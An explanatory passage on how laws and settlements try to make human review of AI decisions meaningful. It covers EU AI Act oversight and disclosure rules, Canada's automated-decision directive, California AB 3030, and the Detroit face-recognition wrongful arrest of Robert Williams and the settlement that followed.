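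Two checkers could still help if neither sees the other's answer. In the laboratory face-matching study, people who saw the AI's answer from the start followed about 28% of its wrong answers. If two such people made mistakes independently, they would both accept only about 8% of the wrong matches. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, they would both accept about 16%. The real figure could be higher, because a search of a large database returns the faces most like the suspect's, so a wrong match is often a lookalike.

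The two-person rule also has a large exception for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which need not follow it where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Yet their mistakes can get an innocent person detained. Article 26 has a weaker safeguard for police searches of recorded footage. It forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely" on the match.

### Later dates and a softer duty to train

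These oversight rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

| Provision | What it covers | Applies from |
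|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 50 | Disclosure of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses such as face recognition and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A police force could therefore use its existing face-recognition software for more than three years before Articles 14 and 26 apply to it.

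The Omnibus also weakened the Act's duty to train. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Organisations now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any particular level. The European Parliament and Council explain that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small companies most.

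This may weaken protection less than it seems to, because in experiments, teaching people facts about AI has done little to stop them following wrong advice. The bigger loss is that regulators could have turned a duty to reach a certain level into a duty to pass a test, for example by requiring overseers to catch a set share of planted errors. Such a requirement would be hard to base on the new wording.

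### Canada's rules rise with the stakes

Canada's federal government bases the amount of checking a system needs on the harm it could do. A department that wants to use an automated system for decisions about the public first fills in an online questionnaire, and the score puts the system at one of four impact levels. The table summarises the requirements in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as they stood before the latest amendments.

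| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical effect of a decision | Brief and reversible | Short-term and probably reversible | Lasting and hard to reverse | Permanent |
| Expert review of the system | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
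| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Human makes the final decision | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The expert review is a second opinion on the whole system. The department must get and publish this review before it starts using the system, or instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. One review can reveal a fault that would affect thousands of decisions, and the experts have no queue of cases to clear. But they can't catch a mistake in one person's case. At levels III and IV, that is the job of the official who makes the final decision, and she may defer to the system just as a radiologist may defer to a score.

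Proof of training has a similar weakness, since it shows only that an official completed a course, not whether she can spot an error. Departments also answer the questionnaire about their own projects, so they have some reason to describe the stakes as low.

The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* says the changes made systems more transparent and senior officials more accountable, and strengthened testing and monitoring. Its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive applies even if an official makes the final decision. A department therefore can't avoid telling people about a system by adding a human reviewer.

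### When human review removes the duty to disclose

In California and the European Union, human review can remove the duty to disclose AI use. Since January 2025, Californian clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters have had to say so and explain how to reach a person. *California AB 3030* (California Legislature, 2024) exempts messages that a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed". Legislators added this exemption while considering the bill, according to the Medical Board of California (2024).

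The European Commission's *Article 50* requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or altered text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. They need not do so if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and it has been either reviewed by a human or under editorial control.

Both exemptions assume that the review works. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 AI-written messages, and 50 of them contain a serious mistake. If the clinic labels the messages but nobody reviews them, wary patients might question 10 of the 50, which leaves 40 mistakes. If a clinician's review replaces the label, a careful clinician who catches 30 mistakes leaves 20, but a hurried one who catches 5 leaves 45. If the clinic kept both the careful review and the label, and patients still questioned one in five of the mistakes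 that reached them, 16 would remain.

There are still two reasons to offer the exemption. It gives clinicians an incentive to read the messages, and it avoids a label that might lead some patients to distrust and ignore good advice. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure lowered trust even when people said that a human had reviewed the AI's work.

Clinicians may sign off messages without reading them properly. Metnick, a health-care lawyer, urges institutions to stop clinicians' review from becoming a rubber stamp, and mentions concerns that California's exemption could give patients a false sense of security. Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses who nearly always double-checked but hardly ever did so independently, which shows how this can happen.

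In guidelines of July 2026, the European Commission (2026) describes a real review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone who knows the subject, with fact-checking as a minimum. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval do not count. The exemption no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes to the text after an editor has approved it. The public should also be able to find the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easily.

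This is much more precise than "read and reviewed". Fines for breaking the disclosure rule can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But an inspector who sees only the published article can't tell whether the editor checked the facts or skimmed the text. The European Commission also gives an example that is looser than its definition, in which it counts AI-generated public safety warnings as reviewed if a public official approved them, without mentioning what the official checked.

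An inspector could learn more from the drafts. If an editor approved 1,000 AI-written articles without changing anything, either the software is very good or she isn't reading them. The inspector could find out which by planting a few known mistakes in the drafts and checking whether she catches them.

### How a wrong face match leads to an arrest

Wrongful arrests can happen when people check an AI's output but none of the checks is independent. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Face-recognition software had compared a picture from the shop's security camera with a database of photographs and returned an old driving-licence photo of him.

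Police then put Williams's picture in a photo lineup, and a witness picked him out. Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2020 that the witness, a security contractor, had not seen the theft. She had watched the shop's video, so she was comparing the lineup with the same footage the software had used. When detectives questioned Williams, he held the picture of the thief next to his own face, and one of them remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Police could have compared the two faces before they arrested him.

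On paper, the case against Williams had two pieces of evidence, a match and a witness. In reality, the second depended on the first, because he was in the lineup only because a computer had found that he looked like the thief. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls this "essentially" a rigged lineup. (The ACLU is the civil-liberties organisation that represented him.)

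We can illustrate how much such a lineup weakens the evidence with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 50% chance, before the lineup, that the man in the photo is the thief, and that a witness picks the thief 60% of the time when he is there. If she would pick an ordinary innocent man only 10% of the time, her choice raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 86%. But if the innocent man is a lookalike whom she would pick 40% of the time, her choice raises it only to 60%, and a detective who treats this identification like the first will be far too confident.

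The witness can make this mistake without knowing about the software, so hiding the match from her solves only part of the problem. The detective is even less independent because he knows about the match. The ACLU says that police in the known Detroit cases fixated on the person the software had suggested, and that the software does worse on people of colour and on images from security cameras. All three people whom Detroit police wrongly arrested were Black, according to the ACLU of Michigan. One of the women accused after a match was eight months pregnant when police charged her with carjacking.

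### What Detroit agreed to change

Williams sued, and the two sides settled in June 2024. Detroit agreed to change how its police use face recognition and to pay him $300,000 (ABC News, *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*). The agreement combines all three defences against over-trust.

Before holding a lineup, police need independent and reliable evidence, beyond the face match, that links the person to the crime. A match and a lineup together are never enough for an arrest warrant. Before seeking a warrant, the detective must write down which other steps established probable cause, and two supervisors must sign off. The supervisors make informed checks, but the written list gives them specific items to look for, such as a phone record or a receipt.

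The lineup has changed too. Police can't use the photo the software returned or tell the witness about the match. Witnesses see one photo at a time, which makes them less likely to pick whoever looks most like the culprit. They also state how confident they are.

**Disclosure.** Investigators must record the quality of the picture they searched with. They must also record how many other photos of the matched person were in the database but did not come up. If the database held six photos of Williams and the software returned only one, the other five would count against the match.

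If prosecutors charge anyone, police must give them these forms, and defence lawyers may then be able to get copies. This avoids some of the problems with asking authors or lawyers to disclose their AI use, because the form describes the search in detail and can reach a lawyer with a strong reason to look for mistakes. It still depends on police filling in the form.

All Detroit officers must learn the new policies, and investigators who use face recognition get more detailed training on its risks. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* says the city had no policy on face recognition when police used it in this case, and had failed to train officers in its dangers. Detroit police told Michigan Public, in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), that officers were following general policies when they arrested Williams. They said a later policy required three independent sign-offs and allowed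 a match to be used only as a tip.

The settlement is much clearer than most laws about what counts as independent.

| Rule | What it requires besides the match | Is a lineup based on the match enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The decision must not rest solely on the match | The article does not say |
| Maryland law | "Additional, independently obtained evidence" | Unclear |
| Detroit settlement | Independent evidence beyond both the match and the lineup | No |

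A detective in Williams's case could have argued that his decision did not rest "solely" on the software, because a witness had agreed with it. The ACLU of Maryland saw the same gap in its state and urged police there to specify that a lineup held after a match is not independent evidence.

### Whether the settlement has worked

It is still unclear whether the settlement has prevented any wrongful arrests. Detroit had only three known cases in the seven years from 2017 to 2023, so even an absence of new ones would prove little. At that rate, the city would have had a more than one-in-three chance of seeing no new case between the settlement and December 2026, even if nothing had changed.

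The count of known cases is also unreliable. Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer on the case, told reporters that people arrested after a match and a lineup often face heavy pressure to plead guilty. An innocent person who does so appears in the records as a correct match.

The agreement provides for two better sources of evidence. Fortune (2024) reports that police must review their face recognition cases from 2017 to 2023 and notify a prosecutor if they find an arrest made without independent evidence. The review could show how often detectives relied on a match and a lineup alone, including when the suspect was guilty. The new forms could then show whether the practice had stopped. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, so police have a reason to keep good records until the summer of 2028.

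If wrongful arrests fall, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible, because they all took effect together. The ban on relying only on a match and a lineup looks like the strongest, since it does not depend on anyone's ability to recognise a face or resist a suggestion. However, some correct matches will not lead to an arrest because detectives can't find other evidence against the suspect.

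### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who worked with Chen on the experiment about defendants' risk, thinks that most laws requiring human oversight rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials could overrule it, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful".

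His first objection is that people can't do what these policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice, overrule right advice and are poor at telling the two apart. His second is that requiring a human check can therefore make a flawed system look safe, because a government can defend it by pointing to a checker who can't catch the flaws. The rule also lets the public blame a mistake on the official who accepted the recommendation, although her managers bought the system and its maker designed it.

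Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine this case and approve or reject it. Canada's published expert reviews come closest to this among the rules described here, but the directive does not specifically require a department to test whether its officials catch the system's errors. Article 14 requires that people *can* oversee a system effectively, but does not require results showing that they do.

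The evidence supports Green's first objection only in part. The physicians who treated an invented disease failed at oversight, but the senior radiology trainees and LendingClub's staff seem to have succeeded, probably because they had knowledge or information of their own to check the machine's answer against. These results weaken the claim that oversight fails in general and give more reason to test it in each setting.

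Some legal scholars argue that human oversight matters even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because it makes a particular person accountable for the outcome. Someone denied a benefit may reasonably want a person to hear their appeal. But it is fair to blame an official for an error only if she had the time, information and authority to reach a different decision.

One could also object that Green sets the bar too high. Decisions made without an algorithm have errors too, and a long wait for evidence could keep a useful system from people who would benefit. The Swedish screening trial tested the radiologists and the AI together before other regions adopted the system, but it needed more than 100,000 women, and a small council can't run a trial that large.

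A council could still run a much smaller test. It could give its officials 200 old cases in which the software's recommendation was known to be wrong, mixed with a larger number in which it was right. The council could then estimate the share of errors they catch to within about seven percentage points. It could also measure how often they reject correct recommendations. A police force could do the same with closed cases by giving detectives files that contain a false match and counting how many detectives ask for a warrant.
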